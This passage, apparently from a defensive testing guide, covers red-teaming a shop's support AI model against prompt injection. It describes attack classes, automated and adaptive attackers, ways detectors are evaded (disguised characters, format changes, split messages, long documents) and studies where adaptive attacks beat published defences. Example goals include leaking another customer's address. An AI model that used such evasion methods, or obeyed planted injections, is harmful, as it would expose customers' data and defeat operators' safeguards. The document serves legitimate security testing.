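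Leaving out a class of attack can make an assistant look stronger than it is, but never weaker. An attacker can choose the class, so the assistant is only as robust as its result against the class it resists least. Suppose it withstands the best available attack in 95% of scenarios for each of five classes, but in only 70% for scenario framing. A test without scenario framing would give 95% as the worst result, which is 25 points too high, and nothing in the test data would reveal the error.

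The gap can appear even when the attacker is free to use any technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By their account, the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash model withstood up to 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, a form of structural spoofing. The restricted attacker succeeded more often, presumably because the unrestricted one spread its attempts over other methods and never made full use of this one. A passage from Google's report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that Gemini 4 Argon significantly outperforms 3.8 Flash on all the report's injection tests. The figures are therefore more useful for designing tests than for judging the resistance of Google's latest model.

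Coverage and ASR can rank attackers differently. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another testing system, ASPIRE, in which a search that kept refining successful attacks had an ASR of 45.5% but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept exploring found 81, with an ASR of 40.0%. The second search would be more useful to a team that wants a list of gaps to repair.

### AutoPI

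AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026, tests one scenario at a time. It can start with a fixed injection from the benchmark. A language model called the generator then writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using a definition and usually an example from PIAtlas. The system places each injection in the agent's input, runs the agent, and uses the benchmark's own check to determine whether the injection succeeded.

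If an injection fails, the same language model diagnoses the failure from the transcript, then writes three new versions with the same sub-technique. The procedure allows up to 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success. An alternative strategy skips the taxonomy and rewrites the benchmark's own injection up to 600 times.

The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on AgentDojo. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers: PIMiner, which collects successful strategies in a library; Climbing the Hill (CtH), which trains an attacking model by trial and reward; and AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites injections for AgentDojo tasks.

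| Attacker | ASR by scenario | Techniques with a success | Computing time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection | 10.4% | 5 of 34 | Not given |
| AutoPI, full procedure | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 0.6 GPU-seconds |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 0.6 GPU-seconds |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 14.5 GPU-seconds |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | At least 4.7 GPU-seconds |
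| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without the workplace suite | 21 of 34 | 2.9 GPU-seconds |

The ASR column compares the attackers at roughly equal compute, except that AutoDojo had about three times as much. The technique counts for the three rivals come from longer runs. AutoDojo also does not support the workplace suite, the hardest of the four. On the other three, AutoPI's full procedure reached 73.6% and its rewriting strategy 86.9%.

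CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full procedure but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes contained a claim of authority. A defender who used only CtH would see that the model was weak but would learn little about encoding, switching language or fiction, all of which also worked. AutoPI's two strategies show the same trade-off between success rate and variety of techniques. In 529 attempts, rewriting the fixed injection broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, all of which had appeared by attempt 100. With the same number of attempts, the full procedure broke fewer scenarios but was still finding new techniques after attempt 100.

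Results on the stronger target are much less decisive. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, AutoPI's full procedure broke six of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and CtH broke five each. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo supports, AutoPI broke six and AutoDojo broke four. Damianakis and Psounis correctly describe this as a 20% to 50% higher ASR, but the difference is only one or two scenarios. AgentDojo's fixed injection alone broke four of the 97. AutoPI succeeded with nine techniques from five classes, the widest coverage of any attacker, but this too is based on only six successes.

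AutoPI's run counts and GPU-hours are more useful for planning. The full procedure took 305,400 agent runs and about 96 GPU-hours on Qwen. Without the rewrites, it took 91,000 runs and 29 GPU-hours, and still found 26 working techniques, more than any rival. This shorter procedure would need at most 133 attempts for each of the shop's 20 paths, or 2,660 runs in total. The tester could use it as a first search for gaps before repeating the important cases.

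AutoPI's coverage score is circular, because the system builds its attacks from PIAtlas and then counts them with PIAtlas. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attacker's successes from the text alone. They also compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI's lead narrowed to 22.9 techniques against PIMiner's 20.4. On a measure of variety that didn't use PIAtlas, PIMiner matched AutoPI under one text-encoding model and beat it under another when all scenarios were included. AutoPI led under both models on the scenarios that the fixed injection had failed to break. AutoPI's attacks do seem more varied, but by less than the comparison of 31 techniques with 22 suggests.

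The experiment has other limits that affect how a shop could use it:

- AutoPI tries one sub-technique per injection, while real attacks tend to combine several.
- It only covers text, and the benchmark decides where the injection goes. The shop would have to vary the channel itself.
- One open model wrote the injections and diagnosed the failures in every run, so a stronger attacking model might find more.
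- The main runs had no separate detector or other defence around the target.

Testers should read and label each generated test case and count the cases the generator failed to produce. Otherwise, a class may go untested while the spreadsheet shows it as complete. In the AgentDojo scenarios that AutoPI's taxonomy search broke, only 78% of the successful injections contained the requested technique. On IPI Arena, the generator produced no usable text in 24% of the search's attempts because it refused some of the goals.

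### Held-out cases

Suppose a forged tool result in an order note gets the assistant to reveal an address. A developer adds a rule that blocks the heading at the top of the forged result, and the tester reruns the case. The attack now fails, but this shows only that the rule blocks that heading. A forged result with a different heading might still work.

The tester therefore needs cases that the people making repairs have not seen. For the shop, one held-out case for each of the 34 techniques would add 170 runs at five repeats. Each held-out case should use a different sub-technique from the working cases where PIAtlas offers one, and a different channel or goal where possible. A random split of the existing cases would be weaker because near-identical wordings could end up in both sets. All versions of one original injection should stay in the same set.

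AutoPI's comparison with PIMiner shows why the separation matters. PIMiner had built its strategy library on 20 of IPI Arena's 41 scenarios. It broke 16 of all 41, while AutoPI broke 14. On the 21 scenarios PIMiner had not seen, AutoPI broke ten and PIMiner broke nine. These margins are far too small to establish which attacker is better, but the order changed when the familiar scenarios were excluded. The same concern applies to defences, and training a model on a narrow set of attacks can even make it more vulnerable to others.

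Held-out cases lose their value with use. If one succeeds and the tester shows it to the developer, the tester should move it to the working set and write a replacement. Otherwise the held-out set slowly becomes another list of attacks that the shop has written rules for.

### Harmless look-alikes

A customer pastes an email, supposedly from the shop, into the chat and asks whether it is genuine. The email contains instructions to act urgently and confirm bank details, so a detector might well flag the message, even though this customer needs help more than most. The assistant should explain that the email is a scam without following any of its instructions.

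Such messages belong in the test suite as harmless look-alikes. The 1,000 ordinary messages from the baseline may contain very few of them, so the tester has to write some on purpose. The six classes are a convenient guide here as well:

| Class it resembles | Harmless message |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation | A customer switches between English and Polish and includes a long product code |
| Structural spoofing | A customer pastes an error message from the shop's website, complete with tags |
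| Instruction manipulation | A customer asks the assistant to ignore their last message and use a new address |
| Social engineering | A customer says that the parcel contains medicine and is urgent |
| Scenario framing | A customer asks what would happen if they returned an item after 40 days |
| Output coercion | A customer asks for a yes or no answer with no explanation |

The test set should also include harmless look-alikes from the other channels. Product manuals are full of commands, and a courier may write an order note telling someone to ring the bell and leave the parcel with a neighbour. If the only harmless test cases are chat messages, the shop could fail to notice that a detector blocks half its product manuals.

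Every look-alike needs an expected result, just as an attack does. For the new address, the assistant should follow the shop's normal procedure for changing a delivery. For the scam email, it should answer the question without calling any tools. The tester should report false positives on these messages separately from those on ordinary traffic, because look-alikes are deliberately difficult and would distort the overall rate.

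Look-alikes are most informative when paired with a version that contains a real injection. The tester can take the scam email, which addresses a human reader, and add a sentence telling the assistant to send the customer's order history elsewhere. The channel, the user's task and almost all of the text stay the same. A detector that blocks both versions is probably reacting to the scam, while one that passes both has missed the injection.

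## Testing the input filter on its own

The shop's input filter normalises each piece of content, applies a few pattern rules and then passes the text to a trained detector. The tester should run the test cases through this filter alone before attacking the whole assistant.

If an attack on the whole assistant fails, the result doesn't show whether the filter stopped the injection or the model ignored it. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) raise this objection to end-to-end tests such as AgentDojo. They add that an attack success rate doesn't measure how many harmless messages a detector blocks.

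Filter tests are also quick to run. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, timed a small trained detector at about 15 milliseconds per text, and GPT-4o doing the same job at almost eight seconds. At 15 milliseconds each, the shop's 280 test cases and 1,000 ordinary messages would take about 20 seconds. A small detector like this normally gives the same text the same score every time, so one run is enough. Results from a language model used as a detector can vary between runs, so those tests should be repeated.

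An injection that the filter misses is not yet a successful attack, because the model might still ignore it. The tester should leave it out of the attack success rate (ASR) and save its text for the tests of the whole assistant.

### Coverage of the five channels

The tester puts a different harmless marker string in each of the shop's five channels, then gives the assistant tasks that make it read all five. The tester then compares the filter's log with the log of what the model received. If a marker appears only in the model's log, the channel it came from bypasses the filter.

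Order notes are a likely gap because they arrive as a tool result mid-conversation, after the filter has checked the customer's message. Help pages are another, since the shop may have checked them only when it added them to the search index, perhaps with an older detector.

The tester should also switch the detector off in the test copy and send a message. Some applications pass text through unchecked when a detector times out. That keeps the support desk running, but it also lets anyone who can overload the detector get past it.

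### Differences between what the filter checks and what the model reads

Even on a channel that the filter covers, the filter and the model may receive different text. For example, if the application decodes an email after the filter has checked it, the model receives a string that the filter never checked. The safest arrangement is for the application to decode, parse and normalise the text once, then give the same string to both. The tester can confirm that the strings match by comparing the logs of filter input and model input character by character.

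Disguised characters show how much the difference can matter. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, applied 12 character-level disguises to 476 injections and ran them past five injection detectors. The table gives the share of injections that each detector missed, with the disguised figure averaged over the 12 disguises:

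| Detector | Missed in plain text | Missed when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88% |

The two detectors that were almost perfect on plain text missed most of the disguised injections. Hackett and colleagues suggest that a detector's training data can differ from the model's, so the model may understand altered text that the detector does not recognise. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between a raw string and the tokens a model makes from it.

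The table is only a rough guide. The plain-text percentages appear to come from a larger set of 650 prompts that included jailbreaks, and the vendors may have changed their products since April 2025. Hackett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure how well the disguised injections still worked on a model. The shop's own filter has a normaliser, which should undo many of these disguises. The tester can run each disguised case with the normaliser on and off to see how much the detector depends on it.

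Attachments add a step, because a program has to extract their text. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used extraction programs for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li found 19 places in these files where at least one program extracts text that a person cannot see in the normal view, and 12 where at least one drops text that a person can see. Programs can also change the meaning of visible text. In one example, a number format makes Excel display a budget total of $1,000, while the extracted text gives the stored value of $1,000,000.

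Li's attacks contain no instructions, so they are not prompt injection and a detector has nothing to find. But if the filter and the assistant use different extraction programs, the same differences could let an injection in, for example, a speaker note reach the model but not the filter. The tester can check for this with a file that has a different marker in each location, such as the body, header, comments, speaker notes and hidden rows. A marker that reaches only the model indicates a security gap, while text that reaches only the filter can at worst cause a false alarm.

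### The same page in four formats

The format of a text can change a detector's result even when no words are missing. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Perplexity and Purdue University built 38,675 pairs of web pages for training and testing detectors. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well just by recognising a page's topic or layout. The team took 32,187 of the injections from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

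They rendered every page as HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot, and checked that the injection survived in all four. They then compared 16 general models and their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 9,175 of the pairs. The table shows each model's F1 score and the share of clean pages it flagged. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are real attacks, and a perfect detector scores 100.

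| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3; 1.4% | 93.3; 7.4% | 93.0; 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6; 14.3% | 91.3; 15.1% | 91.6; 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5; 4.0% | 84.9; 3.8% | 84.4; 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0; 48.4% | 71.8; 28.8% | 78.4; 39.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9; 66.9% | 71.8; 68.7% | 72.6; 71.1% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the general models, but it flagged about one clean page in seven. GPT-5.4 nano flagged 48% of clean pages when they were in HTML and 29% when they were in Markdown. The format also affected which attacks a model caught. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted. That rule would also combine the false alarms from all three formats.

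Screenshots were harder for some models. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell to 37.5, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images scored 93.3. Customers often send photos of receipts, so the shop should test images separately if its assistant can read them.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Chen and colleagues began with pages that an existing classifier or a set of search patterns had picked out. They had three leading models vote twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were yes. An attack that current models don't recognise would rarely have entered the benchmark. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, so its lead over the general models may be smaller on unfamiliar pages. The shop would learn more from testing a detector on help pages in the format that the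 assistant receives.

### Long documents, other languages and split messages

Li and Liu set a maximum input of 512 tokens for their detector, roughly 400 words of English. If the filter cuts off the rest, an injection at the end of a long email goes unchecked. The tester checks for this by placing the same injection at the beginning, middle and end of a long document.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, isolated the effect of length by expanding 694 short passages to an average of 4,032 words while keeping the same questions and answers. Existing defences lost accuracy or security on the longer versions. The tester can do the same with emails by adding harmless paragraphs around an injection that the filter already catches.

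A common remedy is to divide a document into overlapping windows, score each one and use the highest score. BrowseSafe-Guard does this, so its result doesn't depend on where the injection is. But every window is another chance of a false alarm. A detector that flags 1% of harmless windows would flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 windows if the windows were independent. Windows from the same document aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The shop should still set its threshold using scores for whole documents.

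Some documents will exceed a detector's length limit. Jev 1.13, a detector in the BrowseSafe++ comparison, returned no result for about 12% of the HTML pages because they were too long. The tester needs to find out whether the shop's application blocks such documents or lets them through.

To test how the filter handles different languages, the shop could translate one injection for each of the 34 techniques into its customers' five languages, making 170 injections, each with a harmless counterpart. It should also mix languages within a document. In 24.4% of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, and most of these are English injections on pages in other languages. The benchmark's main scores pool all languages, so they don't show how well a detector handles Polish. PIDS-Bench covers only English.

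PIDS-Bench also covers only single messages, and the detectors it tests don't retain earlier ones. An attacker could therefore split an injection across two chat messages, or between an email's subject line and its body. The tester should score the parts separately and then joined. If the filter flags only the joined version, it needs to check recent messages as a group, which lengthens its input and brings back the problem of length limits.

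*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, an open-source filter that becomes stricter with a sender whose messages repeatedly score just below the threshold. In one test, ten such messages caused the filter to block a later message it would otherwise have passed. This helps against repeated probing, but an attacker could split an injection into parts that all have low scores.

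### From a score to a decision

A trained detector usually gives each text a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the application flags everything at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Chen and colleagues report results for BrowseSafe-Guard at two thresholds, their standard one and one chosen for few false alarms. The catch rates below are calculated from their published F1 scores and false positive rates, using the fact that half of the test pages contained an attack.

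| Format | Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Standard | 97.9% | 1.35% |
| HTML | Few false alarms | 97.2% | 0.83% |
| Markdown | Standard | 93.8% | 7.40% |
| Markdown | Few false alarms | 83.5% | 0.88% |
| Accessibility tree | Standard | 91.9% | 5.77% |
| Accessibility tree | Few false alarms | 83.5% | 1.24% |

In Markdown, the stricter setting removed nearly nine in ten false alarms but missed ten more attacks in every hundred. In HTML, it missed almost no additional attacks, because the detector was much better at telling pages with attacks from pages without them.

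Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that gives similar scores to attacks and difficult harmless texts. Shire and Kim trained three types of detector and tried every threshold for each. They wanted an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of harmless texts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections. No detector achieved both at any threshold. The best type flagged about 23% of the harmless texts at its most favourable setting.

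Thresholds don't transfer well either. When Shire and Kim trained one type of detector five times with different random seeds, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The shop therefore needs to reset its threshold whenever it retrains the detector or the vendor updates it. It should choose the threshold on one set of messages and report the error rates on another, because a threshold tends to perform better on the messages used to choose it than on new traffic.

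### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, and one in 1,000 is an attack. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages.

| | Messages a day | Share flagged | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 1% | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 109.4 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms, or about 9%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real, because attacks would make up a much larger share of the messages.

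If attacks are rarer, an alarm is almost useless for judging an individual message. With one attack in 100,000 messages, the shop would still get 100 false alarms a day, but only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At the earlier rate of one attack in 1,000 messages, the shop would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. A sample of 1,000 ordinary messages is too small to measure such a low rate with any precision.

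Accuracy, the share of all messages that a detector labels correctly, hides this problem. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analyses entries to the LLMail-Inject competition, where fewer than 1% of attacks fully succeeded. A program that predicted failure for every entry would be over 99% accurate but would find none of the successful attacks. The shop should instead record the catch rate, the false positive rate and the expected number of alarms a day.

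### Harmless text that contains suspicious words

The word "ignore" is common in injections, but a customer might also write "please ignore my last email". Li and Liu tested whether detectors react to such words alone. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text, and chose 113 trigger words with help from three people with security expertise. They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and reviewed the sentences by hand. They called the test set NotInject.

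The table shows the share of these sentences that each detector flagged, along with its results on other harmless texts and on attacks. PIGuard is the later name of InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector.

| Detector | NotInject flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
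| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught the most attacks, but it also flagged almost everything else. LlamaGuard 3 left the harmless sentences alone but missed most attacks. PIGuard was much better balanced but still flagged one in seven ordinary harmless texts. False positives at that rate could easily cause the large loss of benign utility that AutoDojo measured when it added PIGuard to an agent.

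To train PIGuard, Li and Liu gave an early version of the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. When they instead continued training the existing detector, the share of NotInject sentences flagged fell only to 31.9%.

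However, the same language model wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject, in both cases by combining one to three suspicious words, so the improvement may be smaller on real customers' messages. In Shire and Kim's experiments, training on difficult harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on texts they had constructed in a similar way, but not on texts from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its standard test still flagged about a third of the public texts, mainly because their structure resembled an injection, although the source of a text also had a smaller effect. Shire and Kim chose these public texts to be difficult, so the rate should be lower on a support desk's ordinary traffic.

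Later detectors do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 3.5% of the latter. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none at all. LlamaGuard 3's low catch rate shows why a perfect result on harmless sentences is not enough, so the shop would need to see how many injections each of these models catches before choosing one.

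A small set of harmless examples can also hide false alarms. When Munirathinam added a new detector to prompt-shield, F1 on one public test set rose from 0.033 to 0.378, with no new false alarms on its 56 harmless texts. On NotInject, the same addition raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. The shop's own harmless look-alikes are the best test for false alarms because they contain the words and formats its customers use.

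Averages also hide differences between attacks. A version of prompt-shield that used only pattern rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections. The tester should therefore report the filter's misses by technique and channel as well as in total.

### What to do with a flagged item

After flagging an item, the application can block it, remove the suspicious passage, attach a warning or ask a person. The shop can choose different responses for different channels, and the tester should check every response it uses.

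Blocking gives the strongest protection against an injection the detector recognises, because the text never reaches the model, but this also means the model can't correct a false alarm. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent and replacing each flagged page with a notice. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original injected pages, but it also flagged 6.9% of clean ones, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. An attacker who revised each injection up to 64 times still succeeded in 84% of tasks. In 14 cases the attack succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, and some of these attacks were meant to disrupt the user's task. Someone could try the same on the shop by putting an obvious injection in an order note so that the assistant refuses to discuss the order.

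Stripping removes part of the text and lets the task continue. Phan and colleagues' filter, MINE, does this without trying to recognise attacks. It divides a document into short passages and keeps those most relevant to the user's question and most similar to one another. On the long documents, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, though an attacker who knew the method reached 23.2%. The approach depends on injections being off-topic, so an injection about a parcel could survive when the customer has asked about that parcel. The filter could also remove a sentence the assistant needs, such as a change of address.

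A warning can go to the model or to the customer. It leaves the content in place, which limits the damage from a false alarm, but it doesn't block an injection. A model may not act on the warning. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models injected pages in two separate tests, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the classification test. The models received no warning during the task, so the experiment doesn't measure how well warnings work, but it does show that a model able to recognise an injection may still follow it. Warning the customer doesn't help against direct injection, because the customer is the attacker and might learn from the warning which wording to change.

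Having a person review the alarms can correct false ones, but it takes time. If each review takes two minutes, 109 alarms a day take more than three and a half hours of staff time to find nine or ten attacks. Reviewers who approve nine out of ten items may start to approve them without reading carefully. What they see on the screen can also mislead them, since Li's experiments show that a document can look normal in Word or Excel while the extracted text is different. The shop should show its reviewers the text that the model would receive, not just the original file.

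Whichever response the shop chooses, the tester should follow a flagged item through the rest of the conversation, because an email the filter blocked on arrival could still reach the model later through the conversation history or a second lookup.

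## Testing against attackers who adapt

The shop's 280 test cases are a static test set, because the tester writes each injection once and runs it as written, whatever the assistant does. A real attacker whose injection fails can reword it and try again, so the tester also needs to attack the whole assistant adaptively, using what they learn from failed attempts to write the next one.

### The attack loop

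Most adaptive attacks share a structure that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set out as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: the attacker runs each candidate against the system and rates how close it came to the goal.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: the attacker uses those candidates, and the system's responses to them, to write the next batch.

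Suppose the tester wants a courier's note to make the support assistant reveal another customer's address. The filter scores the first candidate note 0.97 and the second 0.60, and blocks both. The third gets through, but the assistant ignores it. After the fourth, the assistant looks up the other customer's order but discloses nothing. All four attempts fail by the shop's definition, yet each comes closer than the last. An attacker who can see those differences knows which candidate to build on, while one who learns only that all four failed is searching almost at random. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues had a separate language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and showed the attacker the target's output.

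Testers should use these ratings only to guide the search. They must use the shop's own success checks to determine whether an attack worked, because an automated attacker can raise its rating without doing any harm. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model got high scores by repeating a string until the target echoed it.

The tester can run the same loop for the shop's outsider and its informed attacker, giving the detector's score for each attempt only to the informed attacker.

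### Four ways to run the loop

In a search attack, a language model writes candidate attacks. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote eight at a time after reading a sample of earlier attempts with their scores. The program stored the best candidates by length and diversity to keep the search from settling on one style. AutoPI, whose attacks follow a taxonomy, is also a search attack. Search needs no training, but it starts again for every scenario.

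Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, making it more likely to write the kinds of injection that have succeeded. Training takes time and hardware, but the trained model can then attack new cases with little further computation. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 examples from one dataset and used it on 13 benchmarks.

Strong defences make this training difficult. In the standard method, the attacking model writes a group of injections for each case. Each gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training then adjusts the model according to each injection's advantage:

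A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one injection in a group of ten succeeds, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The successful injection has an advantage of 3, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.33. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When successes are very rare, the model may also start to copy the first few and stop exploring. Yin and colleagues address this by giving rare successes more weight and rewarding variety while the success rate is low. A trained attacker may therefore fail in a test because it learned too little during training. Running it against the assistant with the filter off would help show whether it works at all.

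Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to find token changes that make the attacker's desired output more likely. They require the model's weights, which the shop doesn't have if it uses a commercial model. They also take a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues calculate that a well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token text. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods.

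Human testers need only the application's normal interface. They can change their approach after a surprising reply, or notice an attack route missing from the test plan. But they are slow, and their skill varies widely.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | When a team would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by a language model | Sending injections and reading the results | Up to hundreds of runs per scenario | As the standard test, repeated after major changes |
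| Reinforcement learning | The same, plus a model the team can train | Hardware and expertise at the start | When it has many scenarios or frequent releases |
| Gradient methods | The target model's weights | Very large numbers of queries | When it hosts an open-weight model or detector |
| Human testers | The application's interface | Wages or prizes | Before launch, and when the assistant gains a tool or channel |

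The shop should start with search, since it can run 20 paths through a ready-made tool without training anything. It could then pay people to spend a few days on the four high-risk paths.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to succeed. The original papers reported ASRs near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them.

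The team tested eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static attack was AgentDojo's standard template. The search attack had up to 800 attempts per scenario and needed only one to succeed. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The median counts only the scenarios where the search attack succeeded.

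| Defence | Type | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median attempts to first success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
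| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting marks text to separate trusted from untrusted content, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Neither made the attacker's work much harder. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON flags an injection, on the assumption that the untrusted content caused the call.

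The other four defences did no better. RPO adds a protective prompt to stop jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model for the same purpose. Attacks succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases and against Circuit Breakers in 100%. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input. The attack evaded this check and made the target model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

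The researchers could learn little from a low static ASR about how a system would perform under adaptive attack. With no defence, GPT-5 Mini had a static ASR of 0% and an adaptive ASR of 75%.

Many of the successful injections read like ordinary workplace notes, so the four detectors could flag them only by also flagging many harmless texts. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. The search received each detector's score and verdict, which an outsider attacking the shop would not see.

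Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Their figures support this, with the median number of attempts rising from 13 with no defence to between 21 and 46 with a detector. Those extra attempts are of some use to a shop that suspends accounts after ten flagged messages, provided that the detector doesn't stop the assistant from doing its job.

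With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about how MELON worked. When it had that information, it wrote injections that behaved differently if the task was to summarise, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat all 40 challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They didn't know whether a defence was in place, so they may have found fewer weaknesses than informed testers would. The researchers recommend giving human testers the details of every defence.

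The study left out defences that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against such defences. The results therefore provide little evidence about controls outside the model.

### Adapting or just trying more often

The adaptive attacker in that study could revise its injections and also had up to 800 attempts, so the difference between static and adaptive attack success rates reflects both advantages. A tester who wants to know why an assistant failed needs to separate their effects.

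An experiment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closer to isolating the first. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. Staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in the workplace environment, then tested the attacks on the remaining tasks. The ASR was 11% for the strongest existing attack and 81% for the strongest new one. Because the test used different tasks, the new attacks could not have succeeded just by fitting the examples used to write them. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

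To measure the effect of repetition separately, CAISI ran five attacks 25 times each without changing them. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The increase was smaller because the attacks differed in how often they worked, and repetition helps most when an attack works only some of the time.

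*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) compared two attackers given the same number of attempts. One made independent attempts, while the other could read each result before trying again. The second had a higher attack success rate (ASR), and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Adaptation therefore helps an attacker beyond the benefit of repeated attempts.

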